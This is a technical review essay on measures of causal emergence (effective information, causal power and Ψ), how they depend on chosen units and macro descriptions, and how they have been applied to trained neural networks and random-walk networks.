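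### Copies and double counting

Suppose the macro-variable is a persisting bit carried by a single unit. Then Ψ is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding a second unit that always holds the same value does not change how the macro-variable behaves, but the formula now subtracts the bit twice, so Ψ falls to −1. With ten such units, Ψ would be −9.

Copies can also hide a macro-variable that is emergent by this theory's definition. We can add a separate persisting bit D to the parity example and let M be the pair (P, D).

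| Macro-variable | Units | I(M; M′) | Sum over units | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity P | A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity P | P, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persisting bit D | D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persisting bit D | D and a copy | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| P and D | A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P and D | A, B, D and a copy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P and D | A, B, D and two copies | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The last three rows contain the same emergent parity, but only the first of them passes the test.

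Duplicating a unit can also change EI, because the extra unit adds joint states. A single persisting bit has an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1. If a copy is added, the result depends on how the units behave when an intervention sets them to different values. If each keeps its own value, EI is 2 bits and CP is 1. If both follow the first unit, EI is 1 bit and CP is only 0.5. Ignoring the copy then brings CP back to 1, which would count as causal emergence under the second version of the theory. An observer who doesn't intervene can't distinguish the two cases, because the units have different values only after an intervention.

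Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ for double counting. Their first-order correction is:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R

R is the information about M′ that all n units share. The original formula subtracts it n times, and the correction adds it back n − 1 times. For the persisting bit and its copy, R is 1 bit and the corrected value is −1 + 1 = 0, the same as without the copy. Higher orders of the correction add back the information that smaller groups of units share.

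The pair (P, D) with one copy of D requires the higher-order corrections. Units A and B carry no information about M′, so the four units share no information and the first-order correction leaves Ψ at 0. The full correction, which goes down to pairs of units, adds back the bit that D and its copy share and restores Ψ to 1. It takes longer to compute because the number of groups grows quickly with the order of the correction.

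Sas and colleagues tested the method on simulated birds and real fish, in groups of ten. The simulated birds, called boids, follow rules for staying together, flying in the same direction and avoiding collisions. The researchers ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of the avoidance rule and used the flock's centre of mass as the macro-variable. The fish data were six recordings of sweetfish swimming in a tank.

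| System | Average Ψ | Average Ψ after first-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, medium avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Schools of fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

At the strongest avoidance, Ψ was 0.335, and the correction barely changed it. The original Ψ peaked at medium avoidance, but with the full correction, emergence was highest in the rigid flock without avoidance. Sas and colleagues want to explore the settings more finely before drawing a strict conclusion.

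For ten units the correction multiplies R by nine, so a small error in R matters. The rise from −1.39 to 0.66 corresponds to an average R of only about 0.23. Calculating R requires a redundancy function, a rule for deciding how much information the units share, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one unit carries about M′. This minimum is quick to compute and behaves much like the alternatives in systems whose variables follow bell curves.

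The correction can also give the wrong answer. Let two independent bits D and E persist in separate units, and let M be the pair. The original Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because each bit only copies itself. Each unit carries 1 bit about M′, so the smallest amount is 1 bit and the corrected Ψ rises to 1. But D and E share no information, so a redundancy function that counted only common content would give an R of 0 and leave Ψ at 0. This problem might explain some of the correction in the flocks and schools, because a centre of mass has two coordinates and different animals could carry information about different ones. The analysis is worth repeating with another redundancy function.

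Preparing the data also changes the units. For the boids, Sas and colleagues replaced positions with changes in each bird's distance from the centre of mass, partly to reduce the information the birds share. That distance depends on the other birds' positions, so it isn't a property of one bird alone.

### Deterministic systems

In a one-to-one deterministic system, where each state leads with certainty to one successor and no two states share a successor, EI and CP are already at their maximum, so causal emergence on either score requires some change to the description.

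A deterministic system can still show emergence through degeneracy, as the six AND gates did, if some of its states share a successor. Suppose two units both switch on if both were on a step earlier, and both switch off otherwise. Three of the four joint states lead to the same successor, so EI is 0.81 bits. Grouping those three states raises EI to 1 bit and CP from 0.41 to 1. Relabelling the units can't remove this gain.

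Binning can create a gain in a system that would otherwise have none. For example, suppose a point on a line from 0 to 1 always stays in the same half of the line. It moves 1/8 to the right at every step and returns to the start of its half when it reaches the end. With eight equal bins, every bin leads to exactly one other bin, EI is 3 bits and CP is 1. With four equal bins, half the points in each bin stay there and the rest move to the other bin in the same half of the line. EI falls to 1 bit and CP to 0.5. Grouping the four bins into the two halves of the line raises CP to 1 and leaves EI at 1 bit. This gain of 0.5 in CP comes entirely from the width of the four bins, which makes the point's movement appear noisy.

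Artificial neurons have continuous activations, so Mattsson and colleagues divide the activations into bins to calculate EI. Varying the number of bins from 8 to 64 changed the size of a single connection's EI but not the shape of its curve, which peaked at the same weight, about 2.72 for neurons with a sigmoid activation function. Finer bins require more data, and with 256 bins the sum over single connections sometimes needed millions of random samples to converge. The joint EI of a whole layer is harder to estimate, so they shrank their digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and used hidden layers of only six neurons. Their results support comparisons made with a fixed number of bins, but they don't rule out the effect in the four-bin example.

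Omitting an input can also produce a gain. The parity example seemed to involve chance because B took a random value at each step. Suppose this value comes from a third bit, C, which takes B's old value. The rules are then B′ = C, C′ = B and A′ = A xor B xor C, which keep the parity of A and B unchanged. The three units form a one-to-one deterministic system with an EI of 3 bits and a CP of 1, so no macroscale can improve on it.

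If the analyst leaves C out and it varies at random, the resulting noise lowers CP to 0.5. If the analyst freezes C at 0, the system has no noise, but pairs of states lead to the same next state, and this degeneracy also lowers CP to 0.5. Grouping by parity raises CP to 1 in both cases. The gain depends on leaving C out, and how it is left out determines whether the gain seems to come from reducing noise or degeneracy.

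Ψ is still 1 bit when all three units are included, because C carries no information about the parity of A and B. Ψ can therefore be positive even when emergence is impossible under both EI and CP. Ψ compares a macro-variable with individual units, which can each be uninformative even if the complete microstate determines everything.

Hoel discusses the objection that causal emergence would be impossible if the laws of physics were one-to-one at the lowest level. He calls this condition stringent and says it is an open question whether physics meets it. Even if it does, he argues, the theory would still help researchers choose a scale when they don't know the microscale, can't easily model it or can't avoid noise at the finest level they can observe or manipulate. That is a good reason to use the theory, but it makes the emergence relative to what researchers can measure, so a gain found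 in such a system could disappear with better instruments.

Comolatti and Hoel add that even a tiny amount of irreducible noise can grow into substantial uncertainty over many steps. Suppose that unit A never changes and unit B flips with a probability of 0.001 at each step. CP is 0.994, and ignoring B raises it by only 0.006. If the analyst treats 1,000 steps as one, the probability that B has changed is 0.43. CP falls to 0.507, and ignoring B now raises it by 0.493. EI shows no gain in either case. Irreducible noise does allow a macroscale to raise CP, but the size of the gain depends on which time step counts as micro.

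### Are some units privileged?

Mediano and colleagues accept that their measures change with the units and call this "not a bug, but rather a feature". Their theory is about how a whole relates to its parts, so they expect the conclusions to change if the parts do. They also treat probabilities as descriptions of what an observer knows, which includes the choice of units.

This defence is consistent, but it limits what a positive result means. Rosas and colleagues write that emergence always refers to "a given microscopic partition". They suggest that a system which can host emergence under all reasonable choices of unit might have a stronger kind. The test has to exclude some choices, because an analyst can always treat the whole system as one unit. Their theory requires at least two units for emergence, so no system would pass if every choice counted.

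Looking at how the parts interact can rule out some choices. *Coarse grains*, a paper on the physics of large-scale descriptions, argues that grouping particles by position is often natural because they interact mostly with others nearby, but that space isn't the only criterion and the dynamics should determine the grouping. In *Emergence*, a multidisciplinary review, McKenzie (2025) points to intermediate scales at which new entities form and interact only weakly with one another. He argues that researchers should privilege neither the parts nor the whole.

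In the swap, this criterion favours U and V because each depends on one earlier value, whereas X depends on two and Y on one. In the parity example it favours P and B, where P copies itself and B is random. A and B are harder to describe simply, because each looks random but the two must be coordinated to preserve their parity. If we choose the units with the simplest interactions, the parity is itself a micro-unit and there is no emergence.

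Another criterion is whether someone can set each unit separately, which suits a theory based on interventions. If U and V are physical switches, an experimenter can flip either one alone but must flip both to change X without changing Y. If A and B are physical switches, the same reasoning favours A and B, and the parity is emergent. The two criteria therefore give different answers for the example in which emergence is clearest.

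Of the two, separate intervention seems the better guide for a causal claim, because it specifies what the experimenter is changing. But the resulting units depend on the equipment. Someone whose electrodes stimulate whole regions has different units from someone who can stimulate single cells.

The opposing view is that the choice of micro-units is conventional. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) compares moving from a micro to a macro description with drawing a map, which is selective and serves a purpose. The argument concerns macroscales, but it extends easily to micro-units, because a list of units is also a selection. The result is still a matter of fact once the units are chosen, so two people who agree to use A and B must agree that Ψ is 1 bit. Their only possible mistake is to report the parity as emergent without naming the units.

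Some researchers avoid the problem by asking whether a macro-variable's future depends on the micro state only through the macro-variable's present value. *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls this property information closure. Relabelling the units doesn't affect the test, because it compares the macro-variable with the complete micro state. The parity has the property in both sets of units, but so does B, because the micro state contains no information about a fresh random value. The paper acknowledges that noise can pass such a test without having any causal structure, and Hoel objects that consistency between scales doesn't measure what a macroscale contributes causally.

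Closure and joint-state EI don't change under relabelling because they don't depend on how the system is divided into parts. For the same reason, neither can establish that a whole does more than its parts. That claim requires units chosen for reasons that don't depend on the result. Such reasons are easier to find for the cells of a grid than for a trained neural network, where the units could be single neurons, larger components or directions in activation space.

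## Choosing units in trained neural networks

A trained neural network is easier to measure and manipulate than a brain, because anyone with its weights can record every activation or set it to a chosen value. But the same computation can be divided into parts in several ways. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that theory doesn't determine whether the parts of a language model are neurons, attention heads, experts or layers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that anyone claiming emergence in such a model must describe both the coarse-grained property and the microscopic mechanism behind it. Describing that mechanism requires specifying the units.

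Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector:

next vector = present vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. The attention output comes from several parallel heads, which bring in information from earlier token positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network of neurons that processes each position separately.

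| Unit | Its state | A way to intervene | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number, its activation | Set the number or replace it with noise | Patterns spread over many neurons |
| Attention head | The vector it outputs, or only that vector's length | Switch the head off or add noise to its weights | The MLP neurons, and the direction of the output if only length counts |
| Direction in the residual stream | How far the vector extends along it | Add or subtract a multiple of the direction | Anything the chosen directions don't cover |
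| Whole layer | All its activations together | Fill it with noise or skip it | The structure inside the layer |
| Token position | The residual-stream vector at that position | Change the token or the vector | Which heads and neurons produced the change |

### Neurons and attention heads

The case for using neurons as units rests on the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Inputs of (1, −1) give outputs of (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. The network's computation therefore depends on the axes its neurons define. The title of a 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also favours neurons.

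The argument against using single neurons as units is that the concepts a network uses may not correspond to single neurons. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes a many-to-many relationship, in which a concept involves many neurons and one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Setting such a neuron to a new value therefore affects several concepts at once.

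Heads are larger components with their own weights, and an experimenter can switch each one off. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, chose them partly because they seemed comparable to brain regions. They reduce each head's output to its length, which has the advantage of staying the same when the axes are rotated. But two exactly opposite outputs also have the same length, although they affect later layers differently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification and that they left out the MLP layers, which hold a large share of the parameters.

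### Why the residual stream has no obvious basis

A basis is the set of directions that an analyst treats as separate units. The coordinates in which the computer stores the residual stream vector are largely arbitrary, as we can see by rotating them, even though they are the obvious choice of basis.

Let R be any rotation of the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the stream's vector by one matrix before using it, and multiplies its result by another before adding it back. We can rotate the stream by putting R into every matrix that adds to it, and the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes input from it. Rotating each part of a sum rotates the whole sum, so every head and neuron receives exactly the same inputs as before. The stream's coordinates now represent different things, but the model produces the same text, so no experiment on its behaviour can detect the change.

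Two details of real transformers weaken this symmetry. Some versions of the normalisation step subtract the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate, which can make some coordinates special. Neither gives much reason to think that any particular coordinate is a meaningful part of the model.

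The choice of units changes Ψ here, as it did for the two electrodes. Suppose the source S and the noise N from that example are now directions at right angles in a two-dimensional stream. Each token is one time step, and S is the macro-variable. If S and N are the units, Ψ is 0 as before. If the units are instead axes at 45 degrees to S and N, each unit carries 0.37 bits about the next value of S, while S itself carries 1.20 bits, and Ψ is 0.45. If the units are the coordinates of a 1,000-dimensional stream and S is spread evenly over them, Ψ is 0.61. A researcher could therefore report three different amounts of emergence for the same direction with the same behaviour.

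Effective information (EI) can also depend on the choice of axes, although relabelling discrete states doesn't change it. Setting each coordinate independently to a uniformly random value samples vectors from a cube, and a cube aligned with the new axes contains different vectors from one aligned with the old axes. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction would avoid this problem, but the analyst would still have to choose the variance.

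Many researchers look for better directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the autoencoder approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a learned list. To test a set of features, its researchers subtract the features' contributions from the stream at every token position. They leave the rest unchanged, which preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

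The learned list usually contains more features than the stream has dimensions, so its entries can't all vary independently. For example, three features might point 120 degrees apart in a plane, each either on (length 1) or off. They have eight on/off patterns, but turning on all three produces the zero vector, as does turning on none. If the next step preserves the vector and the autoencoder labels a zero vector "all off", EI is 2.75 bits and CP is 0.92. Merging those two patterns raises EI to 2.81 bits and CP to 1. This counts as causal emergence under both versions of the theory, but it arises only because two feature patterns represent the same vector.

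Features also differ from one autoencoder to another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites a paper by Leask and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. Whether a useful feature is micro or macro depends on the choice of units. A direction spread over many neurons is a candidate macro-variable if the units are neurons, but if the units are features it is a single unit and, by the proof of Rosas and colleagues, can't be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues list the discovery of a new basis among the conditions that can support a claim of emergence, which makes sense only if the units are something other than that basis.

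### Layers and token positions

Layers have a natural order, so the step from one layer to the next can serve as a time step. But a layer's state has more than one reasonable definition. Suppose the first of 12 layers writes the same randomly chosen bit into the residual stream at every token position, and the later layers leave it there. In this example, the layers are the micro-units, the bit is the macro-variable, and each token, rather than each layer, is a time step. If a layer's state is the stream after that layer, all 12 layers carry the bit and Ψ is 1 − 12 = −11. If its state is only what it adds to the stream, only the first layer carries the bit and Ψ is 1 − 1 = 0.

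Large units can also hide joint effects. If two heads in a layer jointly encode a parity, the parity can be emergent when the units are heads but not when the unit is the whole layer.

Token positions suit questions about context because the experimenter can change one word and trace the effects. But the vector at one position isn't a complete state, because the next vector there also depends on vectors at earlier positions. A transition table for one position therefore treats the influence of the earlier positions as noise.

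Time in these networks can run from layer to layer or from one generated token to the next. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel used the first direction and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the second, so their results would be hard to compare even if they had used the same units.

### Effective information in small trained networks

Mattsson and colleagues were the first to study EI in trained networks in detail. One network classified iris flowers and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. Another classified handwritten digits, using only the digits 0 to 4, and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. They trained each network three times from different random starting weights and computed the EI between neighbouring layers at points during training, using ten million random samples.

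EI changed most when the network's error was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat once the network began to overfit, that is, to improve on its training examples but not on new ones. When Mattsson and colleagues added redundant hidden layers to the digit network, accuracy stayed the same, and the sensitivity and degeneracy of the added layers hardly changed. Networks with other activation functions gave broadly similar results.

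Mattsson and colleagues tracked how one description of a network changed over training. They did not group neurons or search for macro-partitions, so the study doesn't show whether causal emergence occurs in a trained network.

The number of samples also limits the results, because a binned input must occur more than once in the data before we can see that it leads to several outputs. With eight bins per neuron, six neurons have 262,144 joint states, so each state occurs about 38 times on average in ten million samples. In a convergence test with eight bins, EI rose at first as samples were added, then fell and levelled off by ten million for layers of up to six neurons.

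The first layer of the digit network has 25 neurons, so there are 33.6 million possible joint inputs with two bins per neuron and about 4 × 10²² with eight. Mattsson and colleagues report that ten million samples were enough for their networks, but that is fewer than the joint inputs here even with two bins. A direct count for this layer would therefore miss most of the uncertainty within each input bin and overestimate EI. The estimate could still look stable as samples were added, because even many more samples would contain few repeated inputs. The hidden layers don't have this problem at eight bins.

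### Different bins at different levels

A simple connection shows why the number of bins changed the size of EI but not the shape of its curve in the tests by Mattsson and colleagues. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a value from another neuron, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and halves it. If both neurons have b equal bins between 0 and 1, the output falls only in the lower half of its bins, and two neighbouring input bins lead to each output bin, so EI is log₂ b − 1.

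| Bins | EI, weight 1 | EI, weight ½ | CP, weight 1 | CP, weight ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |

More bins raise the EI of both connections by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1 bit. The gap in CP, however, shrinks from 0.50 to 0.17. The reassuring result about the curve's shape therefore applies to EI but not to CP.

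Causal emergence compares levels, so using different numbers of bins at each level can create an artificial gain. If an analyst describes the half-weight connection with 8 bins as the microscale and with 64 bins as the macroscale, EI rises by 3 bits and CP by 0.17. Nobody would do this with a single neuron, but it could easily happen with a group average, which an analyst might bin more finely because it is only one variable.

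Even when every variable has the same number of bins, a macro variable can carry information that the binned micro variables lack. If two neurons have activations between 0 and 1, and each neuron and their average are divided into 8 equal bins, half of the 64 joint micro bins straddle an edge between two macro bins. The binned neurons then don't determine the macro state, so the macroscale isn't a coarse-graining of the microscale and the data processing inequality doesn't apply. It is safer to bin the neurons first and build macro states only by merging the joint bins.

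The range of the bins also affects EI. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. But if the incoming weight was 1 and the bins still run from 0 to 1, the incoming connection loses one bit of EI, as the table shows. The main experiments of Mattsson and colleagues used sigmoid neurons, which can't be rescaled this way and whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. Whatever the range, uniform noise may produce activations that the trained network never reaches on real inputs.

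### Tokens as micro, sequences as macro

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, bring the micro/macro distinction to language models through token positions. Their micro variable is a token influenced only by itself, which they obtain by giving the model that token alone. Their macro variable is the last token of a sequence, influenced by all the tokens before it. For a sequence of T tokens, let M(l) be the last token's vector entering layer l in the full sequence, and mₜ(l) the vector of token t on its own. Then

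E(l) = I(M(l); M(l+1)) − (1/T) × [I(m₁(l); m₁(l+1)) + … + I(m_T(l); m_T(l+1))]

They call E "information emergence" and interpret a positive value as a sign that the layer captures the meaning of the whole sequence. They estimate the mutual information by training a separate network to distinguish matching pairs of vectors from mismatched ones, using at least 300,000 sequences.

The main tests used GPT2-large, GPT2-XL, Gemma and OpenLlama, which have between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. On ordinary text, E grew with each token and levelled off around the sixth. In GPT2-XL, the last token of a sentence had 17.26 bits of mutual information between layers with the earlier tokens present and 12.85 bits without them. On artificial lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," E rose at each new country and stayed level at each comma. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt make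 meaning easier to determine, and that larger models score higher.

Much of this follows from the definition. A transformer in normal use is deterministic, so two vectors computed from the same sequence can't share more information than the sequence contains. The sequences here are lists drawn from 25 countries without repeats, and all lists are equally likely. If the layers keep every list distinct, the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of possible lists.

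| Countries so far | Possible lists | Most information possible (bits) | Estimate at the country, GPT2-XL | Estimate at the comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.23 | 9.46 | 9.37 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.75 | 15.32 | 15.02 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.21 | 28.44 | 29.47 |

The staircase already appears in the third column, which involves no model. The information doesn't rise at a comma because a comma adds no possibilities. Any network that kept the lists apart would score 18.21 − 4.64 = 13.57 bits on the fourth country, even if it understood nothing about countries. A network would score below zero only if it lost a great deal of context.

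The choice to subtract the average also affects the sign of the result. Ψ subtracts the sum instead, which would make the result negative for the same network. Each country on its own carries 4.64 bits and each comma carries none, so subtracting the sum would give 18.21 − 18.58, or −0.36 bits.

The estimates exceed the limit, slightly at one country and by more than 11 bits at the fourth comma. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues train and score the estimating network on the same sequences and keep the highest value it reaches. These excess values undermine the comparison between models. Up to the third country, the four models are within about a quarter of a bit of one another. The larger model's advantage appears only at the fourth comma, where GPT2-XL scores 29.47 bits and OpenLlama 85.61, and neither value is possible with 303,600 lists.

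They also passed text written by people and by larger models through GPT2-XL. By the end of the sequence, human text scored 19.4 and text by Claude 3 Opus scored 45.3. They attribute the difference to language models choosing probable words. But more predictable text has less entropy, which lowers the maximum possible mutual information, so this is an odd explanation for a higher score. The figures for ordinary text are harder to dismiss, because there are so many possible sentences that no simple count gives a limit.

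Another problem is that the macro variable isn't computed from the micro variables. The micro values come from separate runs on isolated tokens, and the macro vector has as many dimensions as each micro vector. Chen and colleagues motivate the measure with a parity that persists while its individual bits look random. That is a real coarse-graining, but their measurements on language models have no equivalent. They compare the effect of a longer input with that of a shorter one, and the result seems better described as a measure of how much context survives from layer to layer.

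### Studies of heads and neurons from 2024 to 2026

Later studies mostly use information decomposition. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues prompted Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with tasks in six categories, from grammar correction to social reasoning. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector while the model generated 100 tokens. For every pair of heads, they calculated the synergy and the redundancy that persist from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads on each measure and subtracted one rank from the other.

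Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. In one model, Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at first and developed during training. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced mathematical accuracy more than adding it to redundant or random heads.

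These interventions are good evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but weaker evidence about emergence. A difference in ranks orders the heads but doesn't measure how much synergy there is, so some heads will be at the top even in a network with very little. The study also doesn't identify a macro-variable, because the target is the next state of the pair itself. In the theory of Rosas and colleagues, synergy about the future shows that some emergent variable exists, but not which one.

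The only other unit in the study is the expert, one of several subnetworks among which some models route each token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed DeepSeek V2 Lite only by experts and the other models only by heads. Riedl and Rosas cite the agreement between heads and experts as support across units of different sizes, but it shows only that a similar pattern occurs in different networks with different units. The study didn't test whether both units would give the same result in one network.

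Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, calculated Ψ for a reservoir, a network of 500 neurons with fixed random connections. A trained layer of 10 numbers summarises the reservoir's activity and helps to predict the next input. The units are the 500 neurons, and the macro-variable consists of the three main directions of variation in the trained layer. They corrected Ψ for information shared by pairs of neurons. Ψ fell until about the tenth round of training and then rose, with half the rise complete by about the fortieth. In control networks trained on scrambled or mismatched targets, Ψ fell but didn't recover.

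Ψ was negative throughout, as Rajpal and Goodman expected with 500 overlapping units, so they interpret only its changes. Because the reservoir's connections never change, the rise in Ψ comes entirely from the macro-variable. Training finds a macro-variable that predicts its own future better, relative to how well single neurons predict it. Using other units, such as the reservoir's main directions of variation, would change the sum that Ψ subtracts but not the self-prediction. Rajpal and Goodman tested several choices of unit for their second measure, which concerns differences between networks, but used only neurons for Ψ.

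Their earlier paper, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), used the same units and macro-variable, and reported that emergence correlated with performance on new data. *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) links emergence and prediction in both directions in similar networks. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the units are the neurons of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Emergence predicted the agents' final reward better than entropy, mutual information and several other standard measures did, but the paper doesn't establish whether emergence drives learning. Such a correlation can be useful even if the units are arbitrary, because a number can predict performance without measuring how far a whole exceeds its parts.

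| Study | Units | Macro-variable | Second choice of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattsson and colleagues | Binned neurons, layer by layer | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Single tokens run alone | Last token of a sequence | None |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads, in pairs | None | Experts, in a different model |
| Rajpal and Goodman | 500 reservoir neurons | Three directions in a trained layer | None for Ψ |

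No study appears to have recalculated emergence in a single trained network under several choices of unit. Riedl and Rosas ask for theoretical reasons for the choice of parts, backed by robustness tests. The missing comparison would take little work. DeepSeek V2 Lite has attention heads as well as experts, so repeating the calculation on the same prompts with heads instead of experts as the units would show whether its middle layers are still the most synergistic.

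## Which macro descriptions are allowed

A partition groups states or nodes into blocks but doesn't specify how each block behaves. If one node in a block always passes a signal on and another often holds it back, the analyst still has to decide what the block as a whole does. All the macro scores for the eight-state chain use the usual method, an equally weighted average of the members.

The same partition can get very different scores depending on how the coarse model is built from it. Analysts also disagree about which results to accept. Some accept any grouping that raises the score, while others first check that the coarse model behaves like the original system.

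### Building a macro-node

Klein and Hoel describe a macro-node as a summary statistic for the nodes it replaces. Each node has a list of probabilities for where a random walker goes next. The macro-node's list is a weighted average of its members' lists, and the types of macro-node differ in how they weight the members.

The simplest type of macro-node weights all its members equally. A second type weights each member by the input it receives, so a node that gets most of the incoming traffic has the most influence. A third uses the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time a walker spends at each node. The fourth has two parts. The first receives walkers and always passes them to the second, which sends them on, and this adds a delay of one step. Klein and Hoel need this type for groups that hold a walker for a while before releasing it. It gives the coarse network a memory even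 if the original network has none.

A three-node graph shows how much the weights matter. From A, a walker goes to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. From B it always returns to A, and from C it goes to A or B with equal probability. We group B and C and keep A separate.

| Summary of B and C | Weight on B | Weight on C | Chance of moving to A | EI (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
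| No grouping | – | – | – | 0.687 | 0.433 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Weighted by input from A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Weighted by stationary distribution | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.952 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The partition is the same in all three grouped rows. With the plain average, EI falls by 0.14 bits, and an analyst would report that grouping damages this network. With either of the other summaries, EI rises by about 0.17 bits, and the analyst would report causal emergence. CP rises in every case, by 0.12 with the plain average and by over 0.42 with the others.

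The plain average does badly because it weights C as heavily as B, although walkers rarely visit C. Equal weights make sense if someone can place a walker on B or C at will, because C is then half of the options. They make less sense for describing what the network does when left alone, since C then hardly matters. Stationary weights combine the two approaches, because EI still weights the macro-nodes equally, but the nodes inside them count according to how often walkers visit.

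The delayed type does not suit this graph, because B returns walkers immediately. If we use it anyway, with stationary weights on the second part and the leftover 5% staying there, EI jumps to 1.49 bits. The coarse network then has almost the maximum EI for three nodes, because it is nearly a perfect cycle, but a walker takes three steps to get around it instead of two. EI rewards this wrong model more than any of the right ones. (It also has as many nodes as the original, so it wouldn't count as a coarser network. In a larger group, that safeguard would be missing.)

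### Leaving parts out

Hoel also allows macro models that omit some units. The analyst can freeze an omitted unit at one value or let it vary in the background as the interventions affect it. Hoel calls the second option black-boxing. In one of his examples, a network of six elements has a higher EI when one of them is black-boxed.

When an analyst leaves out a unit, EI also depends on what happens to that unit and when the analyst records the outcome. Suppose the analyst studies the two bits that swap values at every step, U and V, but leaves out V. If V takes random values, U's next value is random and EI is 0. If V stays frozen at 0, U always becomes 0 and EI is again 0. But if V responds to U and the analyst records U two steps later, U has its original value back and EI is 1 bit, the maximum for one binary unit.

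Hoel declines to say which of these choices are "allowable". He argues that, in general, the more kinds of choice an analyst has, the closer the highest EI gets to the channel capacity. In his example system of eight elements, allowing coarse-graining, then black boxes, and then frozen elements brings the highest EI close to the capacity, which he estimated by trying millions of random input distributions.

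Studies that allow different macro descriptions can find different amounts of emergence in the same system. A study that allows black boxes and frozen units as well as grouped states will find at least as much as one that only groups states, because it takes the maximum over a list that includes all the other study's models.

### Dynamical consistency

A natural way to shorten the list of macro descriptions is to require dynamical consistency, which means that running the macro model gives the same result as running the micro model and then coarse-graining.

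Klein and Hoel measure departures from this with an inconsistency score. They start random walkers from the same distribution on the original network and on the coarse one. At each step t they compare P_M(t), where the coarse network puts the walkers, with P_M|m(t), where the original network puts them after adding up the probabilities within each block:

inconsistency = sum over t of D[P_M(t) || P_M|m(t)]

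D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A score of 0 means the walkers behave identically at both levels.

In the three-node graph, A is the only ungrouped node, so we start the walker there and track the probability that it is at A.

| Step | Original graph | Plain average | Weighted by input | Stationary weights |
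|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.609 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| Long run | 0.488 | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.488 |
| Score over four steps (bits) | – | 0.94 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

The plain average is wrong at step 2, and its divergence then settles at about 0.01 bits per step, so the total grows without limit. Weighting by input from A is exactly right at step 2 and slightly wrong afterwards, while stationary weights are slightly wrong early on and exactly right in the long run. The misapplied delayed node adds 4.32 bits to its score at step 2 alone, because it puts no walkers at A when 95% should be there. In this example, the check rejects both the plain average, which hides emergence, and the misapplied delayed node, which exaggerates it.

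Klein and Hoel tested the stationary type on 1,000 simulated networks of 25 to 35 nodes. After 1,000 steps, only four networks showed any divergence. For real networks, they therefore check each macro-node at step 500 and reject it only if it is still inconsistent.

That result is limited evidence of consistency, because stationary weights nearly guarantee agreement in the long run. With these weights, the block totals of the original stationary distribution are automatically stationary for the coarse network too, so the two networks agree once the walkers' distribution converges. The early steps are a better test, and Klein and Hoel plot them for 15 of the networks. Eight were consistent from the start, and the early divergences in the others were small.

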